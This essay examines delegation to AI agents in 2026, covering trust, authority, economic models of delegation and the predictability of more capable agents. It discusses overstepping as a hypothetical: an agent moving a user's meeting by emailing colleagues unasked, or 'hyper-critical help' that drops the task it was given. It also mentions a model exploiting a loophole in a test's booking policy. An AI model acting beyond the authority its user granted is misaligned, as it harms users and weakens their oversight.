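# Delegating decisions to intelligent software agents, and whether they become less predictable as they grow more capable

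## Software agents, their suppliers and their users

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal on someone's behalf. A traveller can compare fares on an airline's website and pay for one of them. The website is a tool, and it does nothing until the traveller clicks. The traveller can instead tell an agent where they need to be and on which day, and leave it to choose a fare and pay. The agent then makes most of the choices that the traveller would have made on the website.

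In *Applications of Intelligent Agents* (1998), Jennings and Wooldridge explained how agents differ from the components of an ordinary program. When one component calls a function that belongs to another, the second component has no control over whether the function runs, whereas an agent decides whether to act on a request. Their broadest definition of an agent includes even a thermostat, because it monitors the temperature and switches the heating on without supervision. An intelligent agent also had to be flexible, which meant responding to changes in good time, taking the initiative towards its goal, and dealing with people and other programs where that helped.

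They admitted that researchers had no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI company's study of how people use its models, makes the same admission 28 years later. Its working definition of an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The two definitions cover slightly different things (the thermostat doesn't meet Anthropic's). For the user, whether a program chooses its own actions matters more than which tools it has, because a program that runs exactly the command its user typed raises no new question of control, however powerful the command.

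### How a present-day agent works

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a three-day conference in Lisbon for under 900 euros. The user has given the agent access to an email account, a calendar and a payment card.

Such an agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce further text in reply to whatever it receives. On its own, the model can write "book the evening flight" but can't book it. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, turns the model's text into actions. It gives the model memory, permissions and tools for tasks such as searching a website, sending an email or charging a card. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026), a guide for developers from the maker of ChatGPT, uses "harness" for everything around the model, including its instructions.

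The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness sends the model a text containing the user's request, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. If the permissions allow it, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, which then picks the next action.

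For the Lisbon trip, the agent might first search the mailbox for the organiser's invitation, because the user never mentioned the dates. It then opens the calendar and finds a meeting on the afternoon before the conference. Next it searches for flights and finds that the cheapest, at 180 euros return, leaves during that meeting, while an evening flight costs 290. The agent can pay the extra 110 euros, ask the user what to do, or use its access to the mailbox to write to the user's colleagues and move the meeting. The user's request doesn't determine which option it should choose. Nobody wrote this sequence of steps in advance, because each step depends on what the agent found in the previous one.

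The loop ends when the model replies with a final message, or when the user or a limit in the harness stops it. The full record of what the agent read, wrote and did during one run is its trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world after the run. In the guide's example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also warns that behaviour varies between runs, so the same request might produce a different trip on another day.

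### Users, principals and suppliers

The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, usually the user. If the traveller's employer pays for the agent and sets its travel rules, the employer is also a principal, and it may want a cheap hotel when the traveller wants one near the venue.

The supplier is whoever builds, trains or sells the agent. Often this is more than one company, with a developer that trains the model and a provider that writes the harness around it and sells the product. This split limits what each company can see. Thousands of customers build agents on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of their requests belonged to the same piece of work. For these customers, it could study individual tool uses but not the steps before and after them, and it couldn't see whether a person later reviewed the result. If the Lisbon agent came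 from such a customer, the company that trained its model might see a card payment without knowing it was for a conference trip.

Capability means how well an agent achieves set goals across tasks. It is easier to measure than "intelligence" because a tester can set tasks and count successes without first defining intelligence. Capability depends on both the model and the harness, as Anthropic points out in its testing guide. Even a brilliant model might book a flight that leaves during a meeting if it can't access the calendar. The definition doesn't cover whether the agent gets its results in a way the principal would have expected or allowed.

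### What people leave to agents in late 2026

Personal agents became a mass product in the autumn of 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched one called Muse on 8 September. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, reported that it can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. She explained that a chatbot helps to draft an email, whereas an agent can in theory read a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to reply, and send the reply. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, though some of them may never have let Muse do more than look something up.

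OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch statement. At first, only subscribers to a $100-a-month plan could use them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened them to its $20 plan on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

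The Lisbon request is well within what OpenAI advertises. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists making travel arrangements and scheduling meetings among the agent's tasks. The payment card is realistic too. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes Wallet, a feature that lets American subscribers approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT, and notes that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager.

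These agents sometimes start tasks without being asked. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user decides only whether to approve the request, after the agent has decided that the price was worth watching and the refund worth pursuing.

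Programmers have delegated to agents for longer and more heavily. In June 2026 more than 5 million people a week used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth of them were knowledge workers, who used it mostly for work such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts. By late August the head of Codex put the figure at 20 million, according to *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site 虎嗅网. Some of that rise may come from a change in what OpenAI counts, since the milestones it published in July combined Codex with a second product, ChatGPT Work. Anthropic reports that users of its rival agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects that show signs of coding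 agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked on its own before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic suspects that experienced users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it harder tasks.

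These timings predate Muse and dots, and they come from a product for programmers. Software engineering also made up nearly half of all tool use in Anthropic's wider sample, though that sample counts actions, so it gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps. A dot that monitors someone's bills for months doesn't really have a stretch of work to time.

### The argument against relying on direct control

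Jennings and Wooldridge wanted agents because ordinary software made users describe every step of a task, which was hard for people without much computer experience. They proposed programs that could take a vague goal and work out the rest without constant guidance. One limitation they saw was that people must trust an agent before they will be comfortable delegating to it, and they thought building that trust could take time. They also wrote that, "put crudely, an agent must know its limitations". It has to strike a balance between constantly asking for guidance, which distracts the user needlessly, and never asking, which leads it to exceed its authority.

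For the Lisbon trip, an agent that asks about the meeting, the flight, the district and the hotel saves the user little compared with a few browser tabs, but if it asks nothing, it may move the meeting.

For Jennings and Wooldridge this was largely a matter of people getting used to something new, and there is some evidence that people do. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, Anthropic found that about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Part of that gap probably reflects who stays, since people who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach their 750th session. And growing confidence is only good news if the agent deserves it. A stronger version of the worry is about the agent itself, and it would survive even if every user felt perfectly at ease:

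1. A user benefits from an agent only by leaving decisions to it.
2. The more capable the agent, the less its user can foresee what it will decide.
3. So users and suppliers need some arrangement other than direct control.

Direct control here means that the user dictates or approves each action before it happens.

The weakest form of the claim about benefit is hard to deny. A user who picks the flight and the hotel and leaves the agent to type in the card number saves some typing. It is less clear how much users must delegate to gain more than that, since people delegate in several ways and never wanted to make some of the decisions they give up.

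The argument depends mostly on the claim about foresight, which gets little support from cases where the user could have guessed what the agent would do. The reasoning behind the claim is that an agent is useful partly because it finds options its user would miss, and users can hardly predict options they would have missed. Anthropic gives a small example from a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the booking policy and failed the test as written, but by Anthropic's account its solution was better for the user than the one the testers expected. However, the Lisbon user might be unable to guess a single step the agent will take and still be quite sure of reaching the conference for under 900 euros, and a more capable agent ought to make them surer. Whether the claim is true therefore depends a good deal on what the user is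 trying to predict.

Even if both claims are right, the conclusion follows only if surprises can do harm and direct control takes too much time to keep up. An agent with access to a card and a mailbox can do harm, since it could waste the user's money on a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week or send the organiser an email that the user can't unsend. The user could approve every action, but would then spend much of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

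Suppliers can't supervise everything their agents do. OpenAI can't approve each subscriber's purchases, and it has to release an agent without a list of the things the agent will do. In its launch statement for dots, OpenAI makes two promises that are in tension. It tells customers that they will feel the real value of a dot when it delivers finished work before they have thought of asking for it. It also promises, in a later heading, that the user always stays in charge, and the sections under that heading cover access permissions and reviewing and approving actions. If a dot acts before its user has thought of the task, those permissions and approvals have to replace instructions that the user never gave.

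## What a user hands over by delegating, and why

A user who asks an agent for a trip to Lisbon under 900 euros makes some decisions and leaves others to the agent. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) say that someone delegates when they need or like another agent's action and include it in their own plan. The delegator hands over a task, which is an action paired with its intended result. They can specify only the action or only the result, but the definition of a task in Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Socio-Cognitive Model of Trust* requires them to know at least one. Someone who names only a result also delegates whatever action produces it, even if they have no idea what that action will be.

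### Trust is a state of mind, delegation is a decision

People often say they trust an agent when they mean that they let it do something. Falcone and Castelfranchi keep the two apart. For the Lisbon user, trust has four parts. The user wants to reach the conference, believes the agent is able to get them there, believes it will do so in time, and would rather get there through the agent than make the arrangements themselves. (If the agent is the sort of thing that has intentions, the user must also believe that it intends to do the job, so the definition works whether or not language models have any.)

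A user who delegates the trip also decides to reach Lisbon through the agent and not to make the arrangements personally. Someone who sets the agent to work and then books a backup flight themselves may trust the agent a little but hasn't really delegated the trip.

A user may trust an agent only partly, but must either delegate the booking or not. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, describe this decision as a bet. People accept different amounts of risk, so two users with the same opinion of an agent can decide differently. They were arguing mainly against the economist Oliver Williamson, who had said that in commerce "trust" adds nothing to an estimate of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone replied that the estimate leaves out the beliefs it is based on, and that those beliefs affect what people do.

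Suppose a user delegates a trip to an agent and gives it a 90% chance of working out. If the remaining 10% comes from the agent misreading dates, the user can check them, but checking the agent's work won't help if the risk comes from airport strikes. The user's beliefs about what might go wrong also affect how much to delegate. A user who trusts the agent's searching but not its judgement can leave the search to the agent and keep the choice.

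### Four ways to ask for the same trip

A user can specify a task completely, barely at all, or to any degree in between. The Lisbon request could take any of these forms:

| Request | What the user settles | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Book the 19:40 flight on Tuesday for 290 euros and three nights at this hotel." | Every action | Almost nothing |
| "Book the cheapest flight after my meeting and the cheapest hotel within a 15-minute walk of the venue." | The rule for choosing | Which flight and hotel fit the rule |
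| "Get me to the conference for under 900 euros." | The goal and the budget | The whole plan, including what to do about the meeting |
| "If there's a conference this autumn that I should go to, get me there." | Little beyond a wish | Whether to act at all, and then how |

The request for the 19:40 flight is what Falcone and Castelfranchi call closed, or "pure executive", delegation. The 900-euro request is open delegation, in which the user gives the agent a goal and leaves it to find a plan, compare alternatives and pick one. The decisions left to the agent make up its discretion. The request about some conference this autumn is open in another way, because the agent also has to judge whether the condition for acting holds.

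Even the closed request leaves the agent something to decide, because any autonomous agent has to monitor and adjust its actions as it carries them out. If the fare rises from 290 to 296 euros between the search and the payment, someone or something has to decide whether the flight still fits the user's request.

Falcone and Castelfranchi think open delegation is often unavoidable, because the user lacks the local and up-to-date knowledge that a full specification needs. The Lisbon user couldn't have asked for the 19:40 flight without first finding the meeting in the calendar and looking up the fares, which was most of the agent's work.

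The agent can also stretch what it receives. It might do exactly what the user asked, which is literal help. It might do more, such as reserving a table for the first evening ("overhelp"), or reach the same result by another route, such as a train ("critical help"). At the far end is "hyper-critical help", in which the agent serves an interest the user hadn't considered and drops the original task. An agent that noticed the user's passport had expired and renewed it in place of booking anything would be doing this. Falcone and Castelfranchi expected users to welcome most such initiatives. They saw two main sources of conflict: the agent upsets some other part of the user's plan, or it does something that the user never entitled it to do. Moving the meeting could do both. (They also expected more intelligent agents to be less quickly obedient.)

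### Tools, advice and giving up control

A traveller who clicks on a fare makes the choice themselves, even if the website ranks the fares cleverly. They would delegate that choice by letting a program decide which fare to buy, and even a very simple program could do this.

For Falcone and Castelfranchi, delegation doesn't always need a request. In what they call weak delegation, someone relies on something another agent will do anyway, as when the Lisbon user doesn't look up the venue because the organiser always emails the address. In strict delegation, the other agent knows that someone is relying on it and accepts the task. *Delegation as a communicative act* (2009) takes a narrower view, in which one party always communicates the delegation to the other, with or without an option to refuse.

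The difference matters more now that personal agents start tasks without being asked. In OpenAI's example, the agent notices that a television has dropped in price, though nobody told it to watch the price. On the narrow view, the user delegates nothing until they approve the refund request. On the broad view, a user who has come to rely on the agent to notice such things is already delegating, and would have reason to be annoyed if it stopped.

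Neither version fully covers what happens when a user connects a card and a mailbox to an agent. In *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, Castelfranchi (2009) contrasts his basic notion of delegation with the one organisations use, in which the delegator also gives the other party power, resources and some responsibility or duty. The card and the mailbox are power and resources, but it is much less clear that a program can take on the responsibility.

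Taking advice also differs from delegating, because an adviser supplies information and the user still decides. An agent that lists three flights and waits for the user to choose is only advising. But if the user always takes the first flight on the list, there is little difference between advising and delegating.

A user who leaves every choice to the agent can still check the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat checking as a separate action, which the user can keep, give to the agent, give to a third party or drop altogether. A user can therefore delegate a whole trip very openly without abandoning any control, as long as they look at the reservations afterwards. A user who never looks at the confirmation email has given up more control than it seems, even if they dictated every step.

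### When handing over a decision pays

These definitions don't establish that the user has to give up control to benefit, but economists have a small model that helps with this question. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace the model to work Bengt Holmström published in 1984.

Suppose the best time to land in Lisbon lies somewhere in the 24 hours before the conference opens. Call it θ, on a scale where 0 is the start of those 24 hours and 1 is the end. It depends on the meeting, the fares and the hotel. The user has looked up none of these, so every value of θ seems equally likely to them. If the actual landing time is d on the same scale, the user's loss is (d − θ)², the square of the gap between the actual and best times. Because the gap is squared, missing the best time by four hours causes four times the loss of missing it by two.

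An uninformed user who has to pick a time does best to pick the middle, d = 1/2. Their average loss is then

$$\int_0^1 \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \theta\right)^2 d\theta = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083.$$

The agent reads the calendar and the fares, so it knows θ, but it may not choose θ. Say it picks θ + b + ε. Here b is a steady bias in one direction, and ε is a random error that averages zero and has variance s². (Holmström's model contains only the bias. The random error is an addition that suits software.) The distance from the best time is b + ε whatever θ happens to be, so the average loss is b² + s². The user should delegate when

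$$b^2 + s^2 < \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

If the agent makes no random error, its bias must therefore be below about 0.29, or just under seven hours on the 24-hour scale. So an agent that always chooses a time six hours later than its user wants would still do better, on average, than a user who guesses.

For a software agent, b is any consistent tilt in its choices. It could come from training or from instructions the provider wrote into the harness, and might show up as a habit of choosing the safest and most expensive option. In economics, the bias usually reflects the agent's own interests. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption doesn't carry over to AI agents, whose dispositions may diverge from what the user wants without any rival interest behind them. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. An employer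 can offer an employee a bonus for choosing cheaper flights, while a user who knows a software agent's bias can perhaps just tell it to aim three hours earlier.

The s² term is the remaining scatter, which makes the same request produce different trips on different days. Telling the agent to aim earlier doesn't reduce it. More scatter also means the user can accept less bias before delegation stops being worthwhile. If b and s are both 0.2 (nearly five hours each), the loss is 0.08 and delegation is only just worthwhile. If s rises to 0.25 while b stays the same, delegation is no longer worthwhile.

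The 1/12 measures the user's ignorance, and it shrinks quickly as they learn more. A user who already knows which half of the day is right loses only 1/48 by picking the middle of it, so the largest bias worth accepting falls to about three and a half hours. In general, a user who knows less should delegate more, but Anesi and Seidmann give an example with three possible situations in which greater uncertainty makes delegation less valuable. They also point out that the user can do better by ruling out some choices in advance than by allowing all of them.

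The model supports the premise. An agent with no bias and no error always picks the best landing time, but the user can't predict which time that will be. If they could, they would already know θ, and the agent would only save them effort. So the user can fix the choice beforehand if they only want to save typing, but not if they want to benefit from the agent's better information.

Perhaps the user could take the agent's information as advice and keep the decision. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares delegating with taking advice in a model of a principal and a better-informed agent, and finds that delegating is better unless their conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Roughly, a biased adviser shades its advice, the listener discounts it, and information is lost. An agent that reports its findings accurately wouldn't cause that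 loss, so the result is a weaker reason to delegate to software. The main drawback of advice would then be the time the user spends reading and acting on it. That is a few minutes for one flight, but for an agent that handles someone's mail all day, it may be most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Keeping the right to decide

As a compromise, many products have the agent propose and the user approve. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how little control this can leave the user. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

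In their model, a boss and a subordinate each look into a set of projects that seem identical at first. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss learns this, they pick the project they like best. Otherwise they accept the subordinate's proposal, because an alternative chosen without information might well be worse. The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − E)e, although the boss could have overruled any proposal.

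The Lisbon user is in the boss's position. If they look properly into one proposal in ten, and the agent finds something workable nine times in ten, the user decides 10% of the time and the agent 81%. In the other 9%, neither has anything to propose. The user pressed "approve" on every booking and kept formal authority, but a user who approves everything without looking keeps only formal authority. Deimen and Szalay reach a starker result in a model of two company divisions, where the informed party gets its way whoever has the right to decide.

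Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and two of them apply directly to agents. One is overload, since a boss with too many decisions can't look into each. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a woman who leads a research group. If she reviewed them all seriously, she would gain nothing from having the agent. The other condition is urgency, as when a fare expires in ten minutes.

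Still, rubber-stamp approval does more than the 81% suggests. In the model, even the subordinate's favourite project does the boss some good, so an uninformed boss has nothing to gain by refusing. Aghion and Tirole note that this changes if some projects would do harm. The boss can then withhold approval until the subordinate shows that the proposal is harmless. The Lisbon user can do something similar in a few seconds by checking that the dates are right and the total is under 900 euros. This will catch a ticket for the wrong week, though it won't show whether the evening flight was the best choice.

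In the model, a subordinate whose boss keeps interfering puts less effort into finding good projects, and avoiding this is one of the main reasons to give up formal authority. Interference does not reduce a program's effort in this way. Users therefore have less to gain than managers do from giving up the right to overrule, and the main drawback of using that right is the attention it takes.

Some experienced Claude Code users gave up formal authority over each step anyway, by turning on automatic approval. How much real authority they lost depends on how carefully they had been reading the requests before, and they may not have been reading them very carefully. They could also still step in later, an arrangement Aghion and Tirole call "contingent delegation". The agent acts without asking, and the boss can reverse the decision at some loss, so the boss steps in only when the stakes exceed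 that loss. The loss is small for a refundable ticket but probably larger for an email already sent to a colleague.

### Why people delegate badly

People delegate badly even to other people, which is why Milewski and Lewis turned to management research in *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997). A designer can't assume that users will do better with software and hand over the right decisions at the right time, as this section has so far supposed.

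People may keep a decision for themselves because they enjoy making it. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, model managers who get a private benefit from making decisions. Such managers may refuse to delegate even when their subordinates know more about the choice. A traveller who enjoys picking hotels might do the same, but it's hard to call that a mistake, because the traveller is using their own time, while the manager's enjoyment harms the company.

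Another reason is that explaining what one wants takes work. Baum and colleagues summarise the management writer Peter Drucker's classic advice to state the goals and constraints beforehand, stay out of the way during the work, and assess the result afterwards. This presupposes a competent subordinate who has learned, through training and conversation, what the manager cares about. The manager can ask whether the subordinate understands why something matters, and can correct misunderstandings as they surface.

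An AI agent has no professional upbringing of that kind, and Baum and colleagues doubt that a conversation reliably changes its underlying dispositions. They conclude that users have to write down in advance the broader purposes that a human assistant would have absorbed. After five years, a human assistant knows which meetings nobody moves, but the Lisbon agent has to be told or find a clue in the mailbox. For a single trip, writing such things down could take longer than booking the flight.

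### Whether better tools would do

The strongest objection to the premise is that a good enough tool would give users the benefit of delegating without the loss. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defended this view against Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory in two public debates, excerpted in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). "Direct manipulation" was his term for software in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can easily undo it.

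His first example was FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. The user moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind, and the display updated within a tenth of a second. Once fewer than 25 films were left, their titles appeared. The user found a suitable film quickly while still making every choice.

A stronger example was a display of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and many had waited much longer. The display also showed some odd lines, which the researchers first took for a bug. The lines turned out to be young people whom the police in one county had brought in on the same day for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person's eye picks out. If he was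 right, people who have an agent examine the data for them also lose discoveries they wouldn't have known to ask for. He also thought that users who feel in control will take responsibility for their decisions, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermined that.

Maes replied that good displays suited trained professionals working with well-organised data, while she was designing for ordinary people using a web that was unstructured and constantly changing. She argued that these people had more and more to keep track of, and that at some point they would have to delegate. There were also tasks people wouldn't want to do even with perfect tools. She wouldn't fix her car's engine, for example, even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. She was happy to give a mechanic control over the details while she decided which job to have done.

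The landing-time model shows where each of them is right. Let k be the effort it takes the user to find out θ for themselves, in the same units as the loss. They should do so when k is smaller than both 1/12 and b² + s². Better tools reduce k, and for a single choice within one database they can reduce it almost to nothing. Shneiderman's case is also stronger when the choice depends on taste. If the user will only know which hotel they like when they see the photographs, the agent has no better information to offer. But the user must spend that effort again for every decision, and a display only helps while they are looking at it. A good comparison website may well suit someone who takes two trips a year better than an agent would, but probably not someone who takes forty.

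By the end the two had moved closer. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt out of sight as long as what the user saw stayed predictable, much as an engine adjusts its fuel mixture while the driver just turns the key. Maes agreed that users must understand their agents and be able to take back control. The engine analogy fits the Lisbon user less well, though, because they care a good deal about what goes out from their mailbox, while drivers don't care about the fuel mixture.

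Asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes also said that she worked on problems where mistakes do little harm, because it would be very hard to make agents that are always right. This limit on her case matters more now than it did then. Shneiderman answered that operators who can't predict an automatic system tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. Kasbah, an agent from Maes's laboratory, sold second-hand goods for its user. In her example, it asks $12 for a CD, may go as low as $9 and has two months to find a buyer, so the worst sale it can make is $3 below the asking price. The Lisbon user's 900 euros put a similar limit on the money, but nothing in the request limits what the agent may write to the user's colleagues.

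## What it means to predict an agent smarter than oneself

An agent can be predictable in some respects but not others. A Kasbah user selling a CD, for example, could be sure of the lowest price the agent would accept without knowing who would buy the CD or when.

Action predictability is how well an observer can foresee the agent's particular steps. Outcome predictability is how well they can foresee the result, whatever the steps. An observer may also want to know the agent's bounds, meaning the things it won't do whatever happens, and the occasions on which it will fail. These four come apart even in familiar systems:

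| System | Next action | Outcome | Bounds | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20°C | Easy to foresee with a thermometer, hard without | A room at about 20°C | It only switches the heating on and off | Very cold nights, a broken boiler |
| Program that rolls a die | One chance in six of guessing right | About 1,000 sixes in 6,000 rolls | A whole number from one to six | Almost none |
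| Chess engine playing a beginner | Mostly a mystery to the beginner | The engine wins | Legal moves only | Very rare and hard to guess |
| Taxi driver in a city the passenger doesn't know | Each turning is a guess | Arrival at the airport | The car stays on the roads | Rush hour, a closed tunnel |

A taxi passenger would expect to reach the airport even from a different hotel and by different streets, because they know that the driver wants the fare and knows the city. This kind of predictability doesn't require intelligence. Someone away from home can't tell whether their thermostat has the heating on, because that depends on the weather and on whether someone left a window open, but they can be fairly sure that the room is at about 20 degrees. If a system keeps correcting its course towards a target and is able to reach it, people can often predict its results even when they can't predict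 its actions.

### Randomness, opacity and error

People often call a system unpredictable when they mean that it is random, that they can't see how it works, or that it makes mistakes. The dice program is random, and if its generator is good, no amount of study will help anyone guess its rolls correctly more than one time in six. Even if a chess engine always plays the same move in a given position, a beginner can't guess that move, though another engine might. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes a research field devoted to forecasting when AI systems will work, therefore measures predictability relative to the time, data and computing power the observer has.

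An observer can predict what an opaque system will do without understanding how it works. The passenger can't read the taxi driver's mind, but doesn't need to in order to predict where the taxi will go. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee that an observer can predict it. Anyone can read the few lines of the dice program, but this won't help them guess the next roll. In an example from *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a robot fails to deliver a parcel, and engineers may be able to explain the failure afterwards even if they had no way to predict it.

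A system can also be wrong but entirely predictable, like a clock that is always ten minutes slow, and a surprising action can be right. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sae Dol in a game whose 37th move professional commentators first took for a mistake. According to Google DeepMind (2026), which built the program, the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Google Arts & Culture quotes the professional player Fan Hui as saying that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose that move.

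### Predicting success and failure

For many purposes, the useful forecast is whether the agent will succeed at a particular task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog. Two more depend on both conditions in a fairly simple way, and the last two show no pattern that a simple forecaster could find. The owner of the car that does badly in fog can leave it at home on foggy mornings, so it is more useful than its average suggests. A system's "validity envelope" is the set of conditions under which an observer can forecast that it will work.

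The paper's measure of unpredictability is the average penalty that the best affordable forecaster would still pay. For a task that either succeeds (v = 1) or fails (v = 0), one version is

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - v)^2\right],$$

where p̂ is the forecast probability of success and F_b is the set of forecasting methods that fit within a budget b. If the forecaster can find no pattern at all, they do best to forecast the agent's overall success rate p every time, and Q comes to p(1 − p). An agent that succeeds 10% of the time then scores 0.09, one that succeeds half the time scores 0.25, and one that succeeds 98% of the time scores 0.02. So as an agent improves from hopeless to reliable, its results first become harder to predict and then easier. At the two extremes, an agent that always succeeds and an agent that always fails are both perfectly predictable.

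Q measures how well an observer can forecast results overall, so it can hide the fact that the remaining failures are hard to foresee. Suppliers tend to fix the failures they can foresee. An early travel agent might confuse American and European dates, and a user who knew this could check for it. Once the supplier fixes that, the agent fails less often, but its user may not know which errors to check for. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an article from a wiki on the theory of AI, describes the limiting case, an "efficient" agent that never makes a mistake its observer could have predicted.

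### Vinge's principle and Deep Blue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with a recollection by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, but when he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write that story. Such a story is difficult to write because the author has to invent whatever the character thinks of, so the character's ideas can't be better than the author's.

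Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to machines. In domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers weren't that good at chess, so by building it they gave up the ability to foresee its moves, at least without a machine's help.

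The program's developers still knew that it would try to win. As they improved the program, they had more reason to expect it to win but less chance of guessing the winning move. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty.

Uncertainty about what a smarter agent will do differs from uncertainty about a random process. Suppose an observer gives a probability to each move that the chess program Deep Blue might make, even if that means 5% for each of 20 legal moves. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer makes the same forecast for both programs on every turn, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue is bad for its opponent, because Deep Blue rated that move above all the others and had probably found something the observer missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder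 that helps the opponent.

Kasparov may have mistaken a glitch for deep strategy in his 1997 match against Deep Blue. One of Deep Blue's designers said that a glitch stopped the program from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random one. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that Kasparov won that game but was supposedly so shaken that he played too cautiously afterwards.

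A user who sees an agent do something odd has the same problem. If the Lisbon agent books a flight to Porto, it may have found a cheap fare and a convenient train, or it may have confused the two cities. The booking looks the same either way, so the user should interpret it based on how capable they already think the agent is. A user who overrates the agent will mistake its errors for insight.

People manage a mild form of this uncertainty about their own future actions. Before visiting a new city, a driver plans the route but not their individual steps, and trusts their future self with the rest. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses this example to explain Vingean reflection, which means trusting a future self or a successor to pursue one's goals without being able to predict precisely what it will do. Classical decision theory is little help here because it assumes that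 a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what they know, and such a reasoner could work out the smarter agent's moves. Existing mathematical results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as one that aims for an acceptable result rather than the best one.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned Vinge's principle into a formal-looking proof. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to foresee, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. The proof works by contradiction:

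1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Someone who can predict those decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

A person who can predict a smarter agent's decisions can make equally good ones only if the predictions come in time. Someone who takes a month to work out each of Deep Blue's moves has predicted them in some sense, but can't use the predictions in a game.

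The claim that the predictor must be "as smart" as the agent is shakier. A beginner who reads Deep Blue's moves off a screen makes the same decisions as Deep Blue without becoming any good at chess. If copying counts as being as smart, then a superintelligence must be defined as smarter than people equipped with machines, which is a much larger claim than being smarter than any unaided person. If copying doesn't count, the contradiction disappears for anyone who predicts with a machine's help. The proof therefore works best for a person predicting without a machine.

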